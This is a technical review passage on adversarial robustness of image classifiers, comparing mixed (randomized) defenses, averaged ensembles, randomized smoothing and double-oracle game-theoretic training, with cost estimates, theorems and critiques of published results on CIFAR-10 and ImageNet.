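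The CIFAR-10 experiments used mixtures of one to four ResNet-18 networks, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) per network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The finished mixtures were evaluated with AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD that adapts its step size, using 100 steps, five restarts and two losses. Every mixture of two or more networks was a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than the single network, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, training took about four times as long for two networks, eight times for three and twelve times for four.

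Most of the extra time has a simple explanation, which the following estimate illustrates. Training L networks for 200 epochs each means L times as many batches, and every step of every attack needs a gradient from all L networks. Counting ten attack steps and one weight update, the cost relative to a single network is

$$\frac{L(10L+1)}{11}$$

This gives 3.8 for two networks, 8.5 for three and 14.9 for four. The reported times are close to these values for two and three networks and somewhat lower for four. The time therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of networks.

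The one-point gain from mixing is hard to distinguish from chance. Meunier and colleagues ran each set-up twice, for both the single network and the mixtures, and reported the better run. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for a similar network with ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three random seeds. The gain is about twice that standard deviation. Meunier and colleagues concede that the amount of computation the experiments require makes precise conclusions difficult.

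The choice of stopping point can matter more than the mixing. With one to four networks, the version that did best against 20-step PGD appeared around epoch 101. With five, it appeared at epoch 198, near the end of training. Under AutoPGD with 100 steps, however, the five-network mixture had a robust accuracy of 47.6% at epoch 101 and 45.3% at epoch 198. Selecting the epoch by the weaker attack, 20-step PGD, therefore lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points, about twice the gain that the mixtures had shown over a single network.

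Both AutoPGD and the training attack follow the mixture's expected loss, so the evaluation could have missed changes that fool only part of the mixture. This is less of a concern here than in boosted adversarial training, because every member trains against strong attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag later ran tests with ARC and also found that mixing separately adversarially trained networks gains a few points, which strengthens the evidence for a modest gain.

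### A table of ready-made defenses

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* avoids training altogether once it has its list of defenses. For CIFAR-10, its framework, GaME, had seven defenses on the list:

- two that apply random transformations to the image, one of them a single transformation and the other five
- an adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches
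- two spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses
- one that first attacks the incoming image with one network and then classifies the result with another

The attacker had 28 attacks, one tailored to each defense and one to each pair of defenses. For Tiny ImageNet there were four defenses and ten attacks.

The case for mixing these defenses depends on how rarely an attack on one works on another. The researchers took images that every defense classified correctly, attacked one defense at a time, and passed the altered images to the others. On average, 21.62% of the altered images fooled the defense they were passed to, but the rate varied widely between pairs. Attacks on the five-transformation defense fooled the one-transformation defense 95.7% of the time, while attacks on the one-transformation defense fooled the adversarially trained ResNet only 0.4% of the time. Defenses built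 on the same kind of network tended to share weaknesses.

The headline gains are 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet, measured in percentage points over the best single defense in the study. Much of that gain comes from changing what counts as a success. The table separates the steps:

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defense | 45% | 11% |
| One defense drawn with equal probabilities | 51.64% | 18.25% |
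| One defense drawn with equilibrium probabilities | 56.37% | 22.36% |
| Groups of defenses that vote | 63% | 24.5% |
| Groups that vote and may refuse to answer | 82.31% | 57.40% |

In the last row, the defender can refuse to classify an input by labeling it adversarial, and on attacked images a refusal counts as a success. A defense that refused everything would score 100%. To discourage this, the researchers also let the attacker leave an image unchanged, in which case a refusal counts as an error. The 82.31% still counts refusals on attacked images as successes, so it is a more generous measure than robust accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 82.9% with refusals and up to 96.2% without them.

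Without refusals, the gain is 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on Tiny ImageNet. A mixed defense in the strict sense, which draws one classifier per input, gains about 11 points on both. Using the equilibrium probabilities instead of equal ones contributes 4 to 5 points.

The baseline is also uncertain, because the same paper gives the adversarially trained ResNet's robust accuracy as 52% in one place and 45% in another. Against the 52% baseline, drawing one defense at a time gains only about 4 points on CIFAR-10. The payoff table's entries are multiples of at least half a percentage point, which suggests samples of 200 images or fewer, and the standard error for 200 images is about 3.5 points. The subtraction for Tiny ImageNet gives 46.4 points, but the paper reports 45.65, and its conclusion attaches the two headline figures to the wrong datasets.

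A larger weakness is that no attack on the list targets the whole mixture. The equilibrium for CIFAR-10 plays the adversarially trained ResNet with probability 0.365, one of the spiking networks with 0.270 and the five-transformation defense with 0.236. An attack on the list reduces that spiking network's accuracy to zero, but the linear program still gives the network that much weight because the attack rarely fools the other defenses. A white-box attacker would try to fool all three defenses at once.

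MAGE, the attack that the researchers designed for several defenses at once, is too weak to test this. When it targeted the ResNet and the spiking network together, it fooled the spiking network every time but left the ResNet 73.5% accurate, while an attack on the ResNet alone reduced its accuracy to 45%. Against three ordinary networks without any defense, MAGE left accuracies of 63.3%, 31.6% and 45.5%. The researchers concluded that it does not scale well beyond two defenses. Part of the equilibrium's value may therefore come from the lack of a column for a stronger attack in the table, just as A and B looked better when the attacker could not move points separately.

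### Counting the cost of a run

GaME's table takes little compute because the networks and attacks already exist. Running all seven defenses on 22,400 altered images, evaluating the groups and solving the game took 2.9 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the last two steps took only about five minutes of that. The researchers computed each defense's predictions once and reused them for every group. The 2.9 hours exclude training the defenses and generating the attacks, which take most of the compute in a double-oracle run.

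A run with n defenses and m attacks on its lists has trained and stored n networks, stored m sets of altered images, and filled in n × m table entries. Adding one option to each list requires n + m + 1 new entries. If a run starts with one network and "no change" as the only attack, and every round adds one option per player, it has 11 networks, 11 attacks and 121 entries after ten rounds.

One forward and backward pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can serve as the unit of computation. Adversarial training for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD costs 200 × 11 = 2,200 units. The defender's best response costs only 200 units, because it trains on stored images. The attacker's best response in round t is a K-step attack on up to t networks, over the training images and 10,000 test images. After T rounds, with E epochs per network, the total is at most

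$$(T+1)\,E+1.2\,K\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With ten rounds and 100-step attacks, training costs 2,200 units and the attacks cost 6,600. Filling in the table adds at most 24 units, since each entry needs only a forward pass over the test images. The model can then compare longer runs, with and without pruning:

| | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 100 rounds, at most 10 options per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 11 | 101 | 101 |
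| Networks stored at the end | 11 | 101 | 10 |
| Entries in the final table | 121 | 10,201 | 100 |
| Training, in units | 2,200 | 20,200 | 20,200 |
| Attacks, in units | 6,600 | 606,000 | 114,600 |
| Total, in adversarial training runs | 4 | 285 | 61 |

The attacks use most of the compute because the amount they need grows with the square of the number of rounds. Pruning helps mainly by capping the number of networks that each attack must be computed against. These totals are upper limits, since the attacker can skip networks that have zero probability in the equilibrium.

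Ten rounds take as much compute as four adversarial training runs if the defender trains each new network on stored attacks, but such a network can fail completely against new attacks. The total rises to 14 runs if each new network instead gets full adversarial training against attacks on itself, and to 64 if each training batch faces a fresh attack on the whole mixture, including the new network, as in Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE. Restarts further multiply the compute needed for attacks.

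Another way to reduce total compute is to use less of it on each best response. Aung and colleagues, working on image generators, added a new pair of networks after every epoch, so each round took only one epoch of training. On CIFAR-10, their pruned method stopped after 288 epochs and used 119 GPU-hours, while the ordinary method ran for a fixed 500 epochs and used 143. Each double-oracle epoch took about 44% more GPU time, so the saving came entirely from stopping earlier. A single epoch is far too short to approach a best response from scratch.

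Double-oracle methods need little storage on CIFAR-10. One altered copy of all 60,000 images takes 184 megabytes, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take 45 megabytes. Eleven networks and ten attacks therefore take about 2.3 gigabytes. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images of 224 by 224 pixels, one stored attack takes about 193 gigabytes and ten take almost two terabytes.

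### Single networks in 2026 and the missing large run

Single networks have meanwhile gained far more robustness than mixing has added. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, whose listed robust accuracies run from 43.21% for a fast training method published in 2020 to 70.69% for a model from 2023. The best entry has since reached 75.28%, about 28 points above the ResNet-18 baseline of 46.95%. Larger networks and different training account for that gap, while mixing has added one to five points under reasonable attacks. Mixing can be combined with stronger networks, but no double-oracle experiment has started from a defense near the top of the leaderboard. Meunier and colleagues used a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, but compute limits restricted their mixture to two members.

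The DONAS-AT score of 57.20% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with scores on this scale because it was measured with PGD. Robust accuracy can vary widely with the attack used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a WideResNet-34-10 defense with 60.44% robust accuracy under the weakest attack tested and 48.10% under the strongest. Even without any correction for the attack, the DONAS-AT score is 18 points below that of the best single model.

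On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, the robust models that Bunzel compares have accuracies between 26% and 64% under AutoAttack. One of the strongest, a large transformer, is 62.12% accurate under attack and 78.80% accurate on unaltered images.

Two searches of preprints posted since January 2025 found no double-oracle or PSRO experiments on image classifiers, at ImageNet scale or below, though they could have missed work published elsewhere. Recent double-oracle research has moved to other games, such as simulated network defense in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) and capture the flag in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*.

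The closest experiment at ImageNet scale is a game in which each player has only two options. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model. The attacker crafts adversarial images on a substitute model, also either defended or undefended, and relies on them to fool the deployed model too. For one attack on ImageNet, the equilibrium is mixed. The defender uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker uses a defended substitute 94.72% of the time, and accuracy falls by 36.07 points. Telling the attacker which model the defender chose adds only 0.18 points to that loss. The attacker never sees the deployed model's gradients, so this result is weak evidence about how much secrecy matters against a white-box attacker facing a mixture. The experiment also doesn't test the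 search for new options, because both players keep the two models they started with.

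## What a mixed defense is and what it is worth

A double-oracle run returns a list of classifiers and a probability for each. The equilibrium guarantee covers a defender who uses these probabilities to draw one classifier at random for each image. Running all the classifiers and combining their answers is more familiar, but it is a different defense with a different adversarial risk.

### Drawing, averaging and smoothing

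If a mixed defense has members f₁ to f_M with probabilities p₁ to p_M, the probability that it returns class c for an image x′ is

$$\Pr[c\mid x']=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\mathbf 1[f_i(x')=c]$$

A mixed defense's chance of error on x′ is the total probability of the members that x′ fools. An averaged ensemble runs every member, adds their scores for each class, and returns the class with the highest total, so the same image always gets the same answer.

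A mixed defense and an averaged ensemble can behave very differently on the same image. Suppose there are two classes, and an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that network 1 gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and network 2 gives it 0.1. A mixed defense that picks each network with equal probability is wrong half the time, because only network 2 is fooled. The averaged ensemble gives "cat" 0.35, so it is always wrong. If network 1 instead gave "cat" 0.95, the average would be 0.525 and the ensemble would always be right, but the mixed defense would still be wrong half the time.

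An averaged ensemble can also do worse than its worst member. Suppose the attacker can fool network 1 on half of the images and network 2 on the other half, and that the fooled network is always very confident while the other is unsure. Each network then has an adversarial risk of 50%, and so does an even mixture, but the averaged ensemble fails on every image. If instead the fooled network were always unsure and the other very confident, the averaged ensemble would never fail. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a mixture's adversarial risk never exceeds that of its worst member, and point out that averaged ensembles have no such guarantee.

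Randomized smoothing is a third method that people easily confuse with mixing. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy with one network f, and returns the most common answer. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, write the ideal version as

$$g(x')=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr_{\eta}\big[f(x'+\eta)=c\big]$$

where η is Gaussian noise. Each noise pattern turns f into a slightly different classifier. A defender who adds noise once and returns the network's answer is therefore using a mixed defense with infinitely many members, a link that Pinot and colleagues also draw. Smoothing is the fixed vote of those members. If 70% of the noisy copies of an altered image get the right answer, the one-draw defense errs 30% of the time and the smoothed classifier never errs. If only 45% get the right answer and there are two classes, the one-draw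 defense errs 55% of the time and the smoothed classifier always errs.

Smoothing can also come with a certificate, which randomly choosing from a list of ordinary networks does not provide by itself. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) proves guarantees for a broad class of randomized classifiers, including randomized neural networks.

### The case for mixing

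The theoretical case for mixing rests mainly on two theorems about slightly different games. Pinot and colleagues study two-class problems with a penalty on the attacker for altering inputs. Without the penalty, the game can have an uninteresting equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, if the two classes are bell curves on a line, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary between them, even when this can't change the classifier's answer, and the defender's best boundary stays where it was. Pinot and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the share of inputs altered from the attacker's payoff, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. They also analyse a version that penalizes the average distance moved.

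With this penalty, the attacker moves only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. The strips on both sides of the boundary then contain only points from the opposite class, so the defender's best response is to swap its predictions there. That gives the attacker new inputs to move, and the cycle repeats. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no pure equilibrium for any λ between 0 and 1.

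Their second theorem constructs a better defense. Let f₁ be any classifier, let the attacker respond to it optimally, and let f₂ be the defender's best response to that attack. If the defender plays f₁ with probability α and f₂ otherwise, the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than f₁ alone whenever

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1$$

The mixture gains on inputs near the old boundary, where no single altered copy fools both classifiers. There the attacker can only fool f₁, which is used with probability α. But the swapped strips also make some inputs further away vulnerable, because the attacker can move them to where f₂ is wrong. Moving them raises the error by 1 − α and incurs a penalty of λ, so the attacker leaves those inputs alone when α is above 1 − λ.

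It follows, though Pinot and colleagues do not state this, that f₂'s probability and the gain on any single input must both be below λ. If the penalty is 0.01, the theorem guarantees a gain of less than one percentage point. The PGD attacks in their CIFAR experiments had no penalty, so the theorem did not apply to them. The theorem also assumes exact best responses, knowledge of the true data distribution, and a defender who can use any classifier given by the sign of a continuous function.

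Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let both players randomize. Their theorem, that the two players' best guarantees then coincide, reads in full

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]\;=\;\max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here μ is a mixed defense and Q is the data distribution after the attacker has moved each input within the budget, possibly at random. The attacker knows the defense when choosing Q on the left side, but not on the right. The theorem covers the 0-1 loss for two-class networks with continuous activation functions.

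The theorem implies only that the best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier, and the two can be equal. They are always equal when nobody attacks, and Meunier and colleagues show that a single classifier can be optimal when the classes are far enough apart. They leave open exactly when randomization is necessary. The theorem also gives no limit on how many classifiers a good mixture needs, and no reason to expect that training will find them.

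### How much mixing can gain

Mixing helps on an image only if the attacker can fool several members separately but not all of them at once. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula:

$$R_\varepsilon(p)=\sum_i p_i\,R_\varepsilon(f_i)-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big]$$

They call π the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player hides a coin and one player wins if the coins match. For a given image, π is the total probability of the members that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of members that the attacker can fool with a single altered copy. Suppose three members have probability 1/3 each and the attacker can fool each of them separately, but one copy can fool at most two. Then π is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

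The formula also implies that mixing is worthwhile exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. In the paper's extreme example, the data consist of a single point, which the attacker can move anywhere within a disc centred on it. Each classifier's boundary is a straight line that touches the edge of the disc at a different place. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. If the defender draws uniformly from all of them, each altered copy fools at most one classifier, which is drawn with probability zero, so the mixture's risk is 0. At the other extreme, if all the boundaries are parallel, the copy that fools the most robust of the vulnerable members fools the rest of them too, and mixing gains nothing.

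With two members, an image falls into one of five cases:

| What the attacker can do | Error rate of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Fool neither member | 0 |
| Fool only member 1 | p₁ |
| Fool only member 2 | p₂ |
| Fool both with one altered copy | 1 |
| Fool either one, but only with different copies | The larger of p₁ and p₂ |

Only the last row favours mixing over both members, and even there two members can at best halve the error. Let q be the share of images in the last row, and let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of the two members. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that mixing beats both members exactly when q > |η₁ − η₂|. The best probabilities are then 1/2 each, and the risk is

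$$\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)$$

For example, if the members have risks of 50% and 55% and q is 10%, the even mixture has a risk of 47.5%. If the second member's risk were 62%, the defender should play the first alone. Uneven probabilities are never the unique best choice for two members, which casts doubt on the 0.9 and 0.1 used in boosted adversarial training. The two ResNet-20 networks in that defense had risks of 54.34% and 100%. Mixing them would have lowered the risk only if q had been above 45.66%, meaning that on at least 84% of the images where the first network was vulnerable, no altered copy fooled both.

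For more members, Dbouk and Shanbhag sort the risks from lowest to highest and prove that

$$R_\varepsilon(p)\;\ge\;\min_{k}\,\frac{\eta_k}{k}$$

Five networks with a risk of 58% each could thus in principle form a mixture with a risk as low as 11.6%, but a mixture of five ResNet-20 networks trained with Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE method had a measured risk of 52.65%. They acknowledge the sizeable gap between theory and practice and see room for improvement. One obstacle they name is that adversarial changes tend to carry over between networks, which keeps q small.

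The same bound gives a rule of thumb that member m + 1 should have at most 1 + 1/m times the risk of member m. The limit is twice the previous member's risk for the second member and 1.25 times for the fifth. This is why BARRE includes the new network in the attack during training. On CIFAR-100, BARRE's robust accuracy was 2.8 to 4.1 points higher than a single network's, depending on the architecture, and 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than that of a mixture of separately trained networks.

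### Which members carry weight

An equilibrium of the restricted game may use only a few of the listed classifiers. With m classifiers and n attacks on the lists, the defender's linear program has an optimal solution that gives positive probability to at most min(m, n) classifiers. With three classifiers and the full threat model, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the defender needs to consider only ten candidates. These are each classifier alone, each even mixture of two, the even mixture of all three, and the three mixtures that give one classifier probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

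The published weights for mixtures of neural networks come from mixtures that were not built by double oracle. In GaME's solution for a table of seven CIFAR-10 defenses, three defenses had 87% of the probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested networks from MRBoost, which trains members one after another for use in an averaged ensemble. When they drew one of five such MobileNetV1 networks at random instead of averaging, the best probabilities gave the last network zero probability. Robust accuracy was 48.91% with those probabilities and 48.05% with equal ones. With BARRE and with separately trained networks, every member kept some probability.

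A member can have positive probability in the mixture and still be much like the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag's figures for separately trained networks can be used with the matching penny gap formula to estimate how different the members are. A single ResNet-20 had a risk of 58.0%, and the mixture of five had 54.2%. If all five have about the same individual risk, the attacker's best single perturbed copy of an input fools on average 93% of the members he could fool one at a time. The figure is 94% for MobileNetV1 and 95% for ResNet-18. Networks that differ only in their random starting points are therefore nearly identical to the attacker. The estimate depends on ARC, the attack used to get these figures, which may miss changes that fool more members at once.

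Greater diversity is easy to get if the members can be fragile, as the DVERGE networks were, but a mixture of those networks did very badly under the ARC attack. A useful mixture needs members that are about equally robust and have different weaknesses, and the evidence so far suggests that it is hard to train members with both properties.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

In the example with infinitely many lines, a fixed vote of the same members would also make no errors, because at every point in the disc nearly all of them are right. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that something similar holds for every two-class problem. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixed defense answers "class 1" on x. For any threshold α, define a fixed classifier h^α that answers "class 1" when h(x) is above α. Then

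$$R_\varepsilon(h)\;\ge\;\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\inf_{\alpha}R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)$$

so some threshold gives a fixed classifier that is at least as robust as the mixture, or comes as close to that as one likes.

The proof can be understood through the gap π. Drawing α at random between 0 and 1 and answering with h^α reproduces the mixed defense, so the mixed defense is also a mixture of threshold classifiers. If the true answer is "class 1", the altered copy with the lowest h fools every threshold classifier that any copy can fool. The gap is therefore zero, and the mixture's risk is the average of the threshold classifiers' risks, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the mixture's. In the three-point example, answering "blue" when at least one of A and B does has a risk of 1/2, and answering "blue" only when both do has a risk of 1. The even mixture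 of A and B has the average of these risks, 3/4, so the first rule is a better defense than the mixture.

For a finite mixture, the threshold classifiers are weighted votes of the members. The defender has to run every member to count the votes, while a mixed defense runs only one. The result also doesn't imply that a single network of the same design could match the mixture, because a vote of five networks is a more complex classifier than any one of them. In another of their examples, no straight-line classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two has a risk of 1/4. Mixing doesn't help when the defender's set of classifiers already contains every union and intersection of its members' decision regions, as the set of all possible classifiers does.

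This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who prove that a mixture can beat any single classifier even when the defender has a very rich set to choose from. The results differ because Pinot and colleagues include the penalty, while Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the plain adversarial risk. Earlier work had shown that some deterministic classifier is optimal for the plain risk in two-class problems.

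With three or more classes, the equivalence no longer holds. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a toy example in which the best randomized classifier is strictly better than every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from graph theory to study this case for discrete data distributions, and concludes that randomization can play a crucial role in multiclass robustness. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem does not rule out an advantage for mixing there, but the size of any advantage for photographs is unknown.

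Averaged ensembles do about as well as mixtures in Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 tests, which compare four networks trained by MRBoost and averaged with four trained by BARRE and drawn at random:

| Architecture | Averaged: robust | Mixed: robust | Averaged: unaltered images | Mixed: unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 46.34% | 46.44% | 76.96% | 75.95% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.36% | 49.38% | 80.14% | 79.54% |
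| ResNet-18 | 52.15% | 52.13% | 85.07% | 83.54% |

The two defenses' robust accuracies differ by at most 0.1 points, and the averaged ensembles are 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. In these tests, the advantage of randomizing over averaging is that the mixtures need only a quarter of the computation per image, though both defenses store four networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that adversarially training one larger network can match the averaged ensembles' robustness with the same amount of computation.

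### Fixing the random draws in advance

Ahmadi and colleagues give a general method for making a randomized classifier deterministic. They draw its random choices t times in advance, store them, and classify every image by majority vote of the t resulting classifiers. The same input then always gets the same answer, which they consider desirable for important decisions.

Their theorem uses two small numbers, γ and δ, chosen by the defender. With probability at least 1 − δ over the stored draws, the adversarial risk of the vote is at most δ plus the share of inputs on which the attacker can push the randomized classifier's error rate to 1/2 − γ or more. That share is at most 2ε/(1 − 2γ), where ε is the randomized classifier's overall risk, so it is at most slightly more than double ε when γ is close to 0. For a risk of 10% and γ = 0.1, the bound on the vote's risk is 25% plus δ. For the CIFAR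 mixtures above, with risks around 50%, the bound exceeds 100% and therefore gives no guarantee.

The loss of up to a factor of two comes from how errors are spread over images. If a randomized classifier errs 40% of the time on every image, a large enough vote is always right, but if it errs half the time, the vote may be wrong on every image because the attacker needs to change only a few votes. An even mixture of two networks has this 50% error rate on every image where one member is vulnerable.

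The number of draws required by the theorem is

$$t=\frac{100}{\gamma^2}\,\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

where |A| is the number of altered copies the attacker can choose from. With up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 colour values, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 87 million votes per image. A mixture with a finite list of members needs no such sampling, because the defender can simply run all of them and weight their votes by their probabilities.

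Ahmadi and colleagues found that a majority vote over 11 fixed networks was slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 than a vote over 30 random draws. The original defense is a ResNet-18 that fills three quarters of its first layer with random filters and draws new ones for every image. Their version fixes the filters at the start and trains 11 such networks. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 63.02% for the fixed version and 62.49% for the original. Under AutoAttack, it was 66.96% and 65.91%.

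These figures may be unreliable because both defenses score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so the evaluation probably didn't attack the votes properly. The theorem also doesn't cover this experiment, because the networks were trained for their fixed filters and were not random copies of one classifier.

### Keeping the draw secret

The gain from mixing disappears if the attacker learns which classifier was drawn before attacking, because the mixture's risk then rises to the average of its members' risks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can query the classifiers without limit but cannot know or influence the random draw.

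The defender also has to draw a new network for every image. If he used the same one all day, an attacker could send harmless images on which the networks are known to disagree, work out from the answers which network is running, and attack it. Even without identifying it, the attacker could try a different altered copy for each member. If there are two equally likely members and a separate copy fools each, one of his two attempts is certain to succeed. With fresh draws, the probability that at least one succeeds is 3/4.

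### Repeated attempts

Fresh draws slow down a persistent attacker but don't stop him. If each attempt on an image has a probability r of causing an error, the probability that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-r)^N$$

If an attacker has a 40% chance of fooling a mixed defense on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 78.4% after three attempts and 99.4% after ten. Against a deterministic classifier that an optimal attacker can fool on 40% of images, the success rate stays at 40%, because repeating the attack on the other images never works. The two defenses have the same adversarial risk, which covers only one attempt per image.

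Whether to assume a single attempt depends on the use. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues study the long-run average error, which suits a defender who loses a little with every mistake. They contrast it with a threat model from Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, in which an attacker makes N independent attempts and needs only one misclassification. The attacker also submits N samples in an earlier security game, from *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018). There, a defense is effective if the attacker's success rate falls sharply, or if the attacker needs a much larger perturbation budget for the same success rate.

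As the number of attempts grows, the attacker's success rate against a mixture approaches the share of images on which he can fool at least one member. That share is at least as large as the risk of the worst member, so given enough attempts, a mixture is no better than its worst member.

A made-up example with realistic proportions shows how a mixture can lose its advantage after a few attempts. Let an even mixture have two networks with a risk of 50% each. One altered copy fools both networks on 36% of images, each network needs a different copy on another 10%, and only one network is vulnerable on a further 8%, split equally between the two. For one attempt, the mixture's risk is 36% + 18%/2 = 45%, five points better than either network alone. It rises to 49.5% for two attempts and 51.75% for three, and approaches 54% after many. Against an attacker who gets three attempts, this defender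 would do better to always use one of the networks.

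## What an approximate equilibrium guarantees within its own game

When a double-oracle run stops, the defender has a mixed defense and a measured error rate, say 50%. Whether he can conclude that no attack within the threat model would cause more errors depends partly on how close the run came to an equilibrium, but mostly on how good the attacker's oracle was.

### Exploitability and the ε-equilibrium

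Let p be the defender's mixture, q the attacker's, and R the error rate. The exploitability of the pair, which is the gap between double oracle's two bounds, is

$$e(p,q)=\max_a R(p,a)-\min_f R(f,q)$$

The first term is the adversarial risk of p. An exploitability of ε implies an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player alone could gain more than ε. Conversely, an ε-equilibrium has an exploitability of at most 2ε. Here ε is a difference in error rates, unrelated to the attacker's perturbation budget. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players, which halves the figure.

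The game value V lies between the two terms, so

$$\max_a R(p,a)\;\le\;V+e(p,q)$$

If V is 45% and the exploitability is 3 points, the defender's mixture p errs on at most 48% of inputs under any permitted attack, and no other mixture available to the defender is more than 3 points better. Both bounds assume that the maximum and the minimum are computed exactly.

### The attacker's shortfall

Let â be the attack that the oracle actually returned against p. Its shortfall is the extra error rate that a perfect attacker would have caused:

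$$\delta=\max_a R(p,a)-R(p,\hat a)\;\ge\;0$$

If δ is known to be at most d, it follows that

$$\max_a R(p,a)\;\le\;R(p,\hat a)+d$$

This inequality does not involve the attacker's mixture q or the defender's oracle. It holds for any defense, including one from the first round of a run that never came near an equilibrium. Being close to equilibrium also means that the defender could not have done much better.

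The defender's oracle has a shortfall too, δ′, the amount by which the trained network's error rate exceeds the lowest one possible against q. Writing f̂ for that network gives

$$e(p,q)=\big[R(p,\hat a)-R(\hat f,q)\big]+\delta+\delta'$$

Researchers can measure only the bracket, not true exploitability, so a value near zero may mean that the strategies are near equilibrium or that the oracles are weak. True exploitability is never negative, so a negative bracket proves that an oracle failed.

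Theorems about approximate oracles usually assume a limit on how far the oracle's answer falls short of the optimum. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) studies how to advise people rejected by a model on changes that would satisfy several plausible models at once, and its guarantee assumes an oracle whose answer is within ε of the global optimum. Training an oracle doesn't provide such a bound. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* acknowledges this and calls the result of its learned oracle an "empirical equilibrium". *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* adds a learned response to the list of strategies once training converges or after a fixed number of steps, and neither rule limits the shortfall.

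For a neural classifier, δ is unknown because computing it requires the true maximum, which a gradient attack may miss. Without further proof, the only upper bound on the error rate is 100%, so if the attack causes errors on 50% of inputs, the adversarial risk is between 50% and 100%. The same bound applies to each image separately, so the shortfall is zero on any image where the attack already fools every member of the mixture. The capture-the-flag paper relies on a similar bound when its defenders reduce captured flags to zero, since no defense can do better.

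### How large shortfalls are when someone can check

Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall of a learned oracle in games small enough, or opponents simple enough, for the exact answer to be available. They fixed one player's policy and trained a network, aided by a search through possible moves, to beat it. For a version of two-player Texas Hold'em they compared this exploiter with local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and uses a hand-made rule to value positions. The entries below are the amounts that each method could win, in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game:

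| Fixed opponent | Exact best response | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned exploiter found only 69% of the possible winnings against the player who always calls, and local best response found 65% against the random player. The better of the two found at least 98.9% in every row. Local best response has an unfair advantage against the player who always calls, because its rule assumes that its opponent always calls.

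Failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. Timbers and colleagues ran their exploiter against versions of a chess agent from several stages of training. It beat the version trained on 50,000 batches but not those trained on 100,000 or more. They suspect that the exploiter, which started from random weights, never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Strong opponents that are not tailored to the agent also reveal little about how exploitable it is. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what a tailored opponent could have won from the same weak agent. Similarly, testing a defense with attacks built against other defenses reveals little about how exploitable that defense is.

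Gradient attacks on classifiers show similar shortfalls. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. Against every type of model tested, a method based on Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for constrained optimization, found more successful changes than gradient descent did. For both methods, a check after each response excluded changes that a true best responder would not make. Expected-loss PGD fell short by at least 20 points on the ResNet-20 mixture from boosted adversarial training.

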